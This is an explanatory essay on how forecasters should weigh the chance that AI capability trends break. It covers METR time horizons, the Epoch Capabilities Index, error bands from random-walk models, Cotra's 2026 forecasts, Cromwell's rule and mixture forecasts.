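# How much probability to give AI forecasts that break scaling trends

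## Scaling trends and what it means to break one

The measured performance of artificial intelligence (AI) systems has tended to improve along regular curves, and forecasters extend these curves to estimate what later systems will be able to do. Whether or not they say so, they also decide how much probability to give to the curve breaking because progress speeds up or slows down. They have no agreed way to choose that probability. The available methods come from the history of technology, statistics and the working habits of AI forecasters.

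"Scaling trend" can mean two things. A *scaling law* is a fitted relation between the resources that go into a model (computing power or "compute", training data, size) and the model's measured performance. A *capability trend* is a regular curve of measured performance over calendar time. A capability trend can bend even when the scaling law hasn't changed.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to some test score, and that developers multiply their compute by ten every year. The score then climbs 10 points a year. If funding tightens and the next tenfold increase takes two years, the score climbs only 5 points a year. Yearly progress has halved, but a plot of score against compute still follows the same line, with each year's point closer to the last. The scaling law can also break without changing the yearly trend. This happens if a tenfold increase starts to add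 only 5 points and developers respond by raising compute a hundredfold a year, which keeps the score climbing 10 points a year.

Better methods can also steepen the calendar curve. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes overall capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", a name that the AI company Anthropic has used for improvements in algorithms and model design. A multiplier of 3 means that the old method would need three times as much compute to match the new one. In the invented example, suppose compute grows fourfold a year and the multipliers grow 2.5-fold, so that their product grows tenfold. If researchers start finding improvements worth 25-fold a year, the score climbs 20 points a year instead of 10, even though compute grows no faster than before. The scaling law for the old method still describes that method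 correctly.

A recent case has the same ambiguity. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots these figures against release date and finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. Larger training runs could produce this change in the trend over time without any change in the scaling law. Better methods could also produce it, and release dates alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

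### How the two main measures work

Single tests of AI, called benchmarks, wear out. Models soon score close to 100%, and the test can no longer tell a strong model from a stronger one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assume that

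score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, one more unit of capability brings 73% and a second unit 88%, so equal steps in capability buy smaller and smaller gains in the raw score. A fitting routine then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known results, which in the original paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can land on the same scale without ever having taken the same test, as long as other models link their tests. Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of June 2024, sits at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The S-curve absorbs the flattening near 100%, which leaves capability free to rise in even steps. It did: on the paper's original scale the best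 models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67, although neither dates nor compute enter the fit.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI models' time horizons in human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, or uses an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, not the time the model itself spends working. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks, the March 2023 version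 of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has one of 320 minutes, about six and a half doublings in 32 months. METR plots horizons on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same height, so a constant doubling time makes a straight line.

The two straight lines describe much the same growth. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability score (R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). By their conversion, the score's yearly gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long.

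Still, whether a trend looks straight depends on how it is measured. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that tasks get harder for AI in step with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten, and fast growth through that range may reflect the tasks more than the models. The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR revised its suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with largely the same models. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite, so a plateau there could simply mean that the suite has run out of hard enough tasks. METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant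 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

For forecasting breaks, a trend's slope matters more than its level, and it also seems more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis could not test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the result.

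### Four kinds of break

A *trend break* is a lasting change in a trend's slope, or a jump off the trend, that is too large for ordinary error to explain. The examples below assume that the ECI frontier, the best score any released model has reached, is at 160 and rising by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for recent models. The breaks all start today, and their sizes are invented.

| Path | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
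|---|---|---|---|
| Trend holds, 14 points a year | 167 | 174 | 188 |
| Faster slope, 28 points a year | 174 | 188 | 216 |
| Slower slope, 6 points a year | 163 | 166 | 172 |
| One-off jump of 10 points, then 14 a year | 177 | 184 | 198 |
| Plateau | 160 | 160 | 160 |

With a faster slope, the frontier rises further above the old line over time, by 14 points after one year and 28 after two. With a slower slope, it falls further below the line. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR revised its tasks, gives one reason to expect a slower slope. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold each year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. The post's reasoning is that spending on reinforcement learning can grow much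 faster than total compute spending only while it is a small part of the total.

A one-off jump doesn't change the slope. The frontier gets 10 points ahead and stays 10 points ahead. Jumps can also go down. If developers release nothing better for six months and then resume at the old pace, the frontier stays 7 points below the old line. In practice, it is hard to tell a jump from a new slope. In the table, the jump is ahead of the doubled slope at six months, and the doubled slope overtakes it only after almost nine. Todd faced this problem in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had come out ahead of trend on coding tasks. Todd wrote that the result might have been a fluke, or that Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusual amount, which brings future capabilities forward at a rate the company can't sustain. If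 the next few models then arrive late and the frontier drifts back to the old line, the trend didn't break, and some progress only came early.

Past data are least informative about plateaus, the most extreme kind of slowdown. METR declines to fit an S-curve to time horizons because the left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Short flat stretches are normal, because the frontier moves only when someone releases a better model. In Epoch AI's ECI data as of 1 September 2026, no model had beaten the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored twelve weeks earlier. The trend line had risen about three points in that time, but 162.5 was still just inside the 90% range for the next record-setting model.

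### The forecaster's problem

Neither measure is built in a way that guarantees a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating time horizons, which makes the exponential growth "entirely empirical". The regularity is therefore a real finding, but it covers only the years in the data. Whether it continues depends on developers still finding money, chips, electricity, training data and ideas at roughly the old rate. Ho and colleagues call their own extrapolation naive because it leaves out whatever drives the trend.

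The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, takes the same view of the years to 2030. It says that current trends are consistent with continued improvement, and that it is hard to predict whether the recent pace will last. It considers it plausible that progress will slow or plateau, for instance because data or energy run short, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically, for instance because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. This range of outcomes may be enough for a policymaker for now, but a forecaster has to assign a probability to each one.

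If breaks were frequent, long straight stretches would be rare, so a long straight record is evidence that a break in any given year is unlikely. But breaks do happen. The ECI slope rose from about 6 points a year to 14 around the time "reasoning" models arrived in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also finds an acceleration in two other measures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found, in Cotra's account, that the pace of progress at the company had roughly doubled within a year. A forecaster who extends the line and adds only its ordinary error gives such events no probability. Treating every path as equally likely is no better, because it ignores the record.

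Two quantities describe the ground in between. The *break weight* is the total probability that a forecaster gives to outcomes in which the trend breaks before the forecast date. The *penalty* is the factor by which a trend-breaking outcome is marked down relative to an outcome on trend. A penalty of 1 to 9 against the trend means that the forecaster holds a break to be one ninth as probable as the trend's survival. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, the break gets 10% and the trend 90%. In general, with *r* for the penalty written as a fraction and *w* for the break weight,

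w = r / (1 + r) and r = w / (1 − w).

Odds of 1 to 99 are a break weight of 1%, 1 to 19 is 5%, 1 to 3 is 25%, and 1 to 1, which applies no penalty, is 50%. Odds of 1 to 9 are 10%, but they are easily misread as one in nine, or 11%. That error is small, but misreading 1 to 1 the same way gives 100% instead of 50%.

The conversion needs more care when a forecaster penalises several kinds of break separately, because the fractions add up. If a faster slope, a slower slope, a jump and a plateau each get a penalty of 1 to 9 relative to the trend, the fractions total 4/9, and the probability of a break is 4/13, or 31%. To keep that probability at 10% with four equally likely breaks, each needs a penalty of 1 to 36. The total also doesn't show the direction of the break. Two people who agree on 10% can still make very different forecasts if one has a plateau in mind and the other a doubled slope.

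The probability given to a break also needs a date by which the break would happen. If a trend that is still holding has a 10% chance of breaking each year, it has a 41% chance of breaking within five years. A forecaster who uses 10% for both a one-year and a five-year forecast is implicitly assuming that the trend becomes much harder to break.

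## Stating the trend and how far outcomes can stray from it

In the earlier example, a one-off jump puts the ECI frontier at 184 after a year, 10 points above the trend line. Whether that counts as a break depends on how far scores usually land from the line. A 10-point gap is unremarkable if scores often miss by that much, but if they rarely miss by more than 3, something has probably changed. A forecaster therefore needs to choose a trend and estimate an error band around it before calling any outcome trend-breaking.

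### Choosing the trend

Measures with the same name can give very different results. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is around 20 times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks, though its author had expected it to be about 4 times as long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found instead that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

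A constant gap would only move the line up or down, and METR found similar exponential growth, at different levels, in other kinds of work. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied, so one metric could show a slowdown over the same few months in which another stayed on trend.

The choice of starting date can just as easily change whether a result appears to break the trend. In METR's January 2026 analysis, horizons double every 196 days in a fit starting in 2019, every 131 days in one starting in 2023, and every 89 days in one starting in 2024. Over one year, a horizon of 5 hours would grow to about 18, 35 or 86 hours, respectively. A result of 35 hours would be a big acceleration relative to the 2019 fit, on trend for the 2023 fit, and a big slowdown relative to the 2024 fit. A forecaster who picks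 the starting date after seeing the result can therefore reach any of these conclusions.

METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. As of May 2026, the chart had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If a missing model would have set the record, the chart makes the frontier look flatter than it was.

Counting every model as an independent observation makes the band too narrow, because many models are near-copies of one another. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and points out that many are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models.

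The shape of the band depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, a 24-hour forecast that could be off by a factor of two has a band from 12 to 48 hours. A band with the same lower end would run from 12 to 36 hours on an ordinary scale, because it would extend equally far in both directions. The logarithmic scale makes more sense for time horizons because they grow roughly exponentially, although Nguyen and Fithian showed that equal multiples of human time are not always equal steps in difficulty.

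### Deriving the band

The band should also widen with the forecast distance, since a band for next quarter is too narrow for next year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives how quickly it should widen. The paper studies the costs of technologies, which tend to fall by a steady percentage, so its formulas use the logarithm of cost. The same algebra works for ECI points without the logarithm, because they already rise in roughly even steps.

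They assume that in each period the measure *y* moves by a constant drift *μ* plus a random shock *n*:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

The shocks are independent of each other and have a standard deviation of *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Shocks last in this model, so after a bad year, the next year starts from the lower level and nothing pulls the measure back to the old line. The more familiar method fits a straight line through all the points and treats each miss as temporary, but Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

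To forecast *τ* steps ahead, take the average of the last *m* steps as the drift and extend it from the latest value. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive, each with variance K², and over τ steps they add up to τK². The estimated drift is also a little off. As an average of m steps, it has variance K²/m, and because the forecaster repeats the same mistake at every step, the mistake is τ times as large at the end and its variance τ² times as large. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

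error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m).

As an invented example, suppose an ECI-like score strays from its drift by 2 points in a typical quarter (K = 2), and a forecaster with ten quarters of history (m = 10) wants a forecast for four quarters ahead (τ = 4). The variance is 4 × (4 + 1.6) = 22.4, so the standard deviation is about 4.7 points. Future shocks account for 16 of the 22.4 and the uncertain slope for 6.4. The two contributions are equal at ten quarters ahead, and beyond that the slope contributes more.

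The forecaster also has to estimate K from those ten quarters, so Farmer and Lafond replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails. In the example, this widens a band meant to hold 90% of outcomes from 7.8 points on each side to 8.7.

### How the formula did on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on historical data for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk and beer. For each past year, they estimated the drift from the previous five steps and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

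The errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that carry over from one year to the next. When they let each change include a fraction *θ* of the previous year's shock, the predicted errors fitted at nearly every distance with θ = 0.63. But they chose that value because it fitted. When they estimated θ for each technology and averaged the results, they got 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low. The higher value may therefore also compensate for other things the simple model leaves out.

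The correction raises the standard deviation in the example from 4.7 points to about 6.1. The table applies it to the earlier ECI example, where the trend starts at 160 and rises by 14 points a year.

| Distance | Trend value | Standard deviation, independent shocks | Standard deviation, θ = 0.63 | 90% band, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 167 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 160 to 174 |
| 1 year | 174 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 163 to 185 |
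| 2 years | 188 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 170 to 206 |

The jump takes the score to 177 after six months, which is outside the band, and to 184 after a year, which is inside it, so the one-year score alone wouldn't count as a break. A doubled slope, which reaches 188 after a year, and a plateau at 160 are both clearly outside the band by then. A slowdown from 14 points a year to 6 is much harder to detect because the score stays inside the original band for almost four years. A forecaster who kept re-estimating the slope would lower the forecast long before then, although no single score would have shown that the trend had broken.

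This is the best test of its kind, and its thousands of forecasts are far more than any AI trend can offer. But the result may not apply to AI, because the data are about costs. Farmer and Lafond also kept only technologies whose costs fell significantly over their whole recorded history. That removed 13 of the original 66, including nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. A forecaster partway through that history couldn't have known which ones to drop, so the test probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there are also signs that actual progress was slower than predicted, though the data are sparse.

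Technologies that improved faster also strayed further from their trends (R² of 0.87), so rapid progress in AI doesn't justify a narrow band. The historical errors also already include some trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond didn't model breaks separately, but several series have clear ones, which helped raise the errors that θ = 0.63 reproduces. A forecaster who uses the wider band and then adds a separate probability for a break is partly counting the same breaks twice.

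Even a long, steady trend can reverse. Solar modules had been getting about 10% cheaper a year, and Farmer and Lafond had data on 33 yearly changes. Their method still gave about a 5% probability that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Past technology forecasts give little reason to hope that the band will shrink if forecasters replace time with a variable closer to the cause of progress, such as compute. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from time trends with forecasts from experience curves, in which cost falls as total production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

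### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, published predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The longest time horizon METR had measured by then was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median for the longest horizon reported by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

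Those percentiles give an error band that is almost symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, since the median is 1.6 times the 20th percentile and the 80th percentile is 1.67 times the median. If the distribution were normal on that scale, its standard deviation would be about 0.84 doublings, and a horizon above 100 hours would have a probability of less than 1%. Cotra can't have meant that, because she also gave a 10% chance, in the same set of predictions, that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and it is hard to see how that could happen with time horizons anywhere near 40 hours. Stating only the 20th and 80th percentiles leaves the tails unspecified, and most of the probability of a large break is in the tails.

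Cotra (2026) soon revised the forecast, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in early March after METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6. That model came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours (initially 14.5, before METR corrected a mistake in its fitting). Cotra now expected horizons of more than 100 hours by the end of the year on the kinds of tasks METR uses, if anyone could measure them.

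Much of the trouble came from the choice of starting date for the trend. Cotra had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which turns 5 hours into 20. The notes to the Planned Obsolescence post give three alternatives. The 2019 to 2025 doubling time of 212 days gives 16.4 hours at year-end, the 118-day doubling time since 2024 gives about 43, and the 2025 doubling time of three and a half months gives 54. Cotra had raised the median to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster, but 24 is still much closer to the slow trend's 16.4 than to either of the faster estimates.

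Cotra concluded that extending the previous year's trend would have worked better than extending that of the previous seven. Farmer and Lafond, however, found that their errors kept shrinking as they used more history, up to the 16 yearly steps that most of their data allowed. Their evidence is far broader, but it comes from technologies whose rates of progress were fairly stable. Where a slope has recently changed, old data bias the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies. A short window avoids this but increases the expected forecast error. In the error formula, cutting m from ten quarters to four raises the standard deviation of the error a year ahead from 4.7 points to 5.7, not counting the extra difficulty of estimating K from four steps.

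In November, METR published an updated chart, and Kinniment and colleagues reported on the latest models. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. The chart uses new and longer tasks, so it can be compared only roughly with earlier forecasts and trends. A 40-hour week is at Cotra's 80th percentile from January and well short of the 100 hours expected in March. It is more than twice the value on the seven-year trend and close to the 43 hours on the trend since 2024.

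The same year looked much less dramatic on the ECI. Cotra's January forecast extended the trend line from 154 points to 169, at a rate of 15.5 points a year. The record as of 1 September, 162.5, was within about two points of that line, if later rescoring hasn't moved the starting value much.

### Measurement near the top of a benchmark

The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is roughly where Opus 4.5 was in November, and the high end is far above Cotra's 80th percentile for December. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at METR's post-2023 rate. METR's three doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days would have put the February frontier at about 7, 8 and 9.5 hours. The 12-hour estimate is higher than all three projections, but they all fall within its confidence interval.

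The interval exaggerates the doubt about whether Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5, because it mostly reflects how the estimate would change with a different set of tasks, and both models were tested on the same ones. Cotra also looked directly at the hardest software tasks, 19 that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, including four that it solved every time. These results are good evidence that the model was strong, but they do little to show whether its horizon was 9 hours or 30.

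The cause is saturation, which means the benchmark has few or no tasks left that the model can't do. On an ordinary benchmark, a score near 100% has a narrow confidence interval, which can look like precision. A time horizon has no upper limit, so its confidence interval widens instead. Cotra considers this an advantage, because uncertainty about a model's real ability should grow when the model can do every task.

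It also means the analyst's choices start to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested many of them on Opus 4.6. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, so little data constrained the far end of the curve. In one test, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This could only improve the model's results, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures at trivial tasks had been flattening the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

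Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects the drop only shows how much a few tasks can matter. The task lengths are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR reckons that four in five of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 by roughly 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. Applying the correction and leaving out the public tasks gave estimates between 5 and 6 hours.

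Most of these changes lower the estimates for the newest models and barely affect older ones, so they also lower the trend's slope. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time is fairly robust over the whole record, but a claim that the trend has just broken depends on the last one or two points, which are the worst measured.

A more extreme case comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which measured what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. On short-answer tasks, the fitted horizon was 150 minutes, but the model had nearly maxed out many of the benchmarks and there were few long tasks. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming the model would fail them all lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes.

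A forecaster has to add the measurement error to the forecast error before calling such a reading off trend. If the two are independent, their variances add. In the ECI-like example, a measurement error with a standard deviation of 5 points would raise the total standard deviation for a year ahead from 6.1 points to 7.9, so a real jump of 10 points would be only 1.3 standard deviations from the trend line. Slowdowns are just as easy to miss. Longer tasks make both jumps and slowdowns easier to detect, while reporting results to more decimal places doesn't help.

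### Why single tasks make unreliable trends

Benchmark scores can also stray from their trend when nothing unusual has happened to the model. During pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, its average prediction error (the "loss") falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, but its scores on particular tasks often don't follow a smooth curve.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale*, examined how the difference arises in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The right answer's probability has doubled, but the model now picks the wrong answer, so its score on the question falls from 1 to 0. The score also depends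 on how the probabilities of wrong answers change with scale, which the loss curve doesn't predict.

The researchers tested this on five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On one science test, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they compared the right answer's probability only with those of the other options, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. A smoother score that gives partial credit for confidence didn't restore the correlation.

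In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on task performance and pretraining loss. After suitable transformation, the data closely fit a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend.

Forecasts are more reliable if they only need to be approximate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tested predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks, some of which improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. Logistic scaling laws were off by 3.56% on average, compared with 1.99% for a neural network that had learned from the histories of other models without assuming any particular curve. Some apparent breaks in a trend therefore come from fitting the wrong curve.

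*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, reports that loss corresponds to ability across changes in model size, architecture and training settings as long as the pretraining data stay the same. If a developer changes its data between generations, a task score can depart from its earlier trend even though the loss continues to follow its own.

Trends are more consistent when they combine many tasks. Hardy and colleagues measured how consistently scores rise with model size, on a scale where 1 means the slope is the same in every setting. Raw benchmark scores came out at 0.53, which means the slope varied between settings by nearly as much as its own size. A general ability factor that they extracted from all the benchmarks together came out at 0.97. The study compared openly available models of different sizes, not frontier models over time, but the result favours forecasting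 a combined index such as the ECI. A forecast for a single benchmark needs a much wider band, and a surprise there usually reflects the benchmark more than AI progress.

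## Ruling out trend breaks or giving them low weight

Suppose the ECI frontier gains 15 points a year, and the error formula gives a standard deviation of 4.7 points for a forecast one year ahead. If the trend holds, the frontier has a 1.7% chance of gaining at least 25 points in that year. If it did gain 28, a forecaster who had ruled out a trend break would attribute the excess to luck and forecast another 15 points for the next year. A forecaster who had given a break even a low probability could treat the result as evidence of one.

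### The case against zero

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a break after seeing some data is

P(break | data) = P(data | break) × P(break) / P(data).

If the probability of a trend break starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever the data. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised using probabilities of 0 and 1 only for statements that are logically false or true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would have given even the claim that the Moon is made of green cheese one chance in a million, because someone who starts at zero would still not believe it if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

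A forecaster who gives a trend break a one-in-a-million chance can still be persuaded by evidence, but only slowly. In the ECI example, a yearly gain of 28 points is about 46 times as probable if the slope has risen to 28 as if it is still 15. If the years are independent and only those two slopes are compared, a forecaster who started with a one-in-a-million probability of the higher slope would reach 9% after three such years and about 80% after four. A forecaster who started at 20% would reach 92% after the first year.

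Giving an outcome zero probability can also ruin a forecaster's score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines the logarithmic score as ln(x), where x is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a perfect score is 0. If the frontier gains at least 25 points, a forecaster who gave that a 16% chance scores −1.8, one who gave it 1.7% scores −4.1, and one who gave it zero scores minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

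If the gain stays below 25 points, the forecaster at 16% scores worse (−0.17) than the one at 1.7% (−0.02). On average, 16% is the better forecast only if the true chance of reaching 25 points is above about 6.5%. The logarithmic score is therefore a reason to avoid zero, but not to give every imaginable break a high probability.

The infinite penalty also depends on the choice of score. The quadratic score, which uses squared errors, gives a penalty of at most 1 on yes-or-no questions. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* recommends the logarithmic score where the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, as it does for trend breaks. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) also prefers the logarithmic score, because it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, while in other scores the shape of the rest of the distribution can matter more.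 The paper likens a zero probability to free insurance. A forecaster who really gave a break no chance would insure other people against it for free, and could only lose money by doing so.

Philosophers call the general version of Cromwell's rule *regularity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a serious objection to it. Someone who considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely must give zero probability to a bias of exactly 0.5, and nothing seems wrong with that. A smooth forecast curve likewise gives zero probability to a gain of exactly 25 points. This is harmless in practice because forecasters ask about ranges, such as 25 points or more, and the curve gives every range some probability.

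### Mixture forecasts

A *mixture forecast* is a weighted average of several forecast distributions. In this example, the forecaster gives 70% to the trend holding at 15 ECI points a year, 20% to a faster slope of 28 and 10% to a slower one of 8. The weights are invented. The slopes of 15 and 8 come from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI that the ECI rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Each component has a standard deviation of 4.7 points.

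| Component | Weight | Average gain | Chance of gaining at least 25 | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend holds | 0.7 | 15 | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Faster | 0.2 | 28 | 73.8% | 14.8% |
| Slower | 0.1 | 8 | 0.01% | 0.0% |
| Mixture | 1.0 | 16.9 | | 16% |

The chance of a gain of at least 25 points is now about 16%, over nine times what it was under the trend alone, and nearly all of it comes from the faster component. The median rises only from 15 points to about 16. The middle 90% of outcomes widens from 7–23 points to about 6–31. The forecaster can therefore keep the trend as the best guess and still take a large acceleration seriously.

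The slower component has less effect, raising the chance of gaining 5 points or less from 1.7% to 3.8%. It has half the weight of the faster component. It is also closer to the trend, 7 points below it instead of 13 above, so ordinary error already accounts for more of the outcomes it covers. A plateau would extend the lower end of the forecast much further.

Steinhardt and Jagadeesan explain in *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* that the variance of a mixture is the average variance of its components plus the variance of their means. In the example, these are 22 and 35, for a total variance of 57 and a standard deviation of 7.6 points. More than half the variance comes from uncertainty about which path AI is on, which a better estimate of the current slope would do little to reduce.

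They also warn against the common mistake of drawing from all three components and averaging the results. A very high draw from the faster component then almost always gets averaged with ordinary ones. In the example, averaging would put the chance of gaining at least 25 points at about 1%, lower than if the forecaster had ignored breaks altogether. The correct way to draw an outcome from a mixture is to pick one component at random, according to the weights, and draw from that component alone.

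CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, blurs this distinction. It recommends mixtures, but its example combines forecasts of 3 to 4 years and 1.5 to 2 years between breakthroughs into a forecast of 2 to 3 years, with wider intervals. A true mixture would put most of its probability on the two original ranges and little between them.

Each component should be a path that someone could argue for. The faster one could come from AI systems speeding up AI research. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) makes a detailed case for a slowdown. It splits AI capability into the contributions of base models and reasoning, and fits an S-curve to each. It estimates that the base-model curve started to flatten just after the first reasoning model came out in September 2024, and that the reasoning curve would soon flatten too. Capabilities would then level off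 unless developers found another breakthrough as big as reasoning. METR's results from November 2026 showed no plateau. A forecaster might now give the slowdown less weight, but nine more months of growth don't rule it out.

### Leaving part of the belief open

The forecaster in the example had to specify exactly what a break would look like. The *ε-contamination model*, from robust statistics, doesn't require this. Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang (2019), in *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence*, start from the difficulty of settling on any single prior distribution, and consider a whole neighbourhood of priors around the one the analyst first chose. *Model selection and sensitivity analysis for sequence pattern models* (2008) writes this neighbourhood as

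π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq,

where π₀ is the original distribution, ε is a share of belief between 0 and 1, and q can be any distribution from a set that the analyst considers plausible.

Suppose π₀ is the forecast that the trend holds, ε is 0.3, and q can be any forecast. If q assigns no probability to gains of 25 points or more, the chance of such a gain is 0.7 × 1.7%, or 1.2%. If q assigns them all its probability, the chance is 31.2%. The worked mixture gives 16%, with two-thirds of q on the faster slope and one-third on the slower. The range for a gain of 5 points or less is also 1.2% to 31.2%, because q could put all its probability on a slowdown instead.

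Contamination avoids the problem of zero probabilities because it adds εq, which can give some probability to an outcome that π₀ gives none. Al-Labadi and colleagues also study a geometric version, which multiplies powers of the two distributions, so any outcome with zero probability under π₀ still has zero probability in the result.

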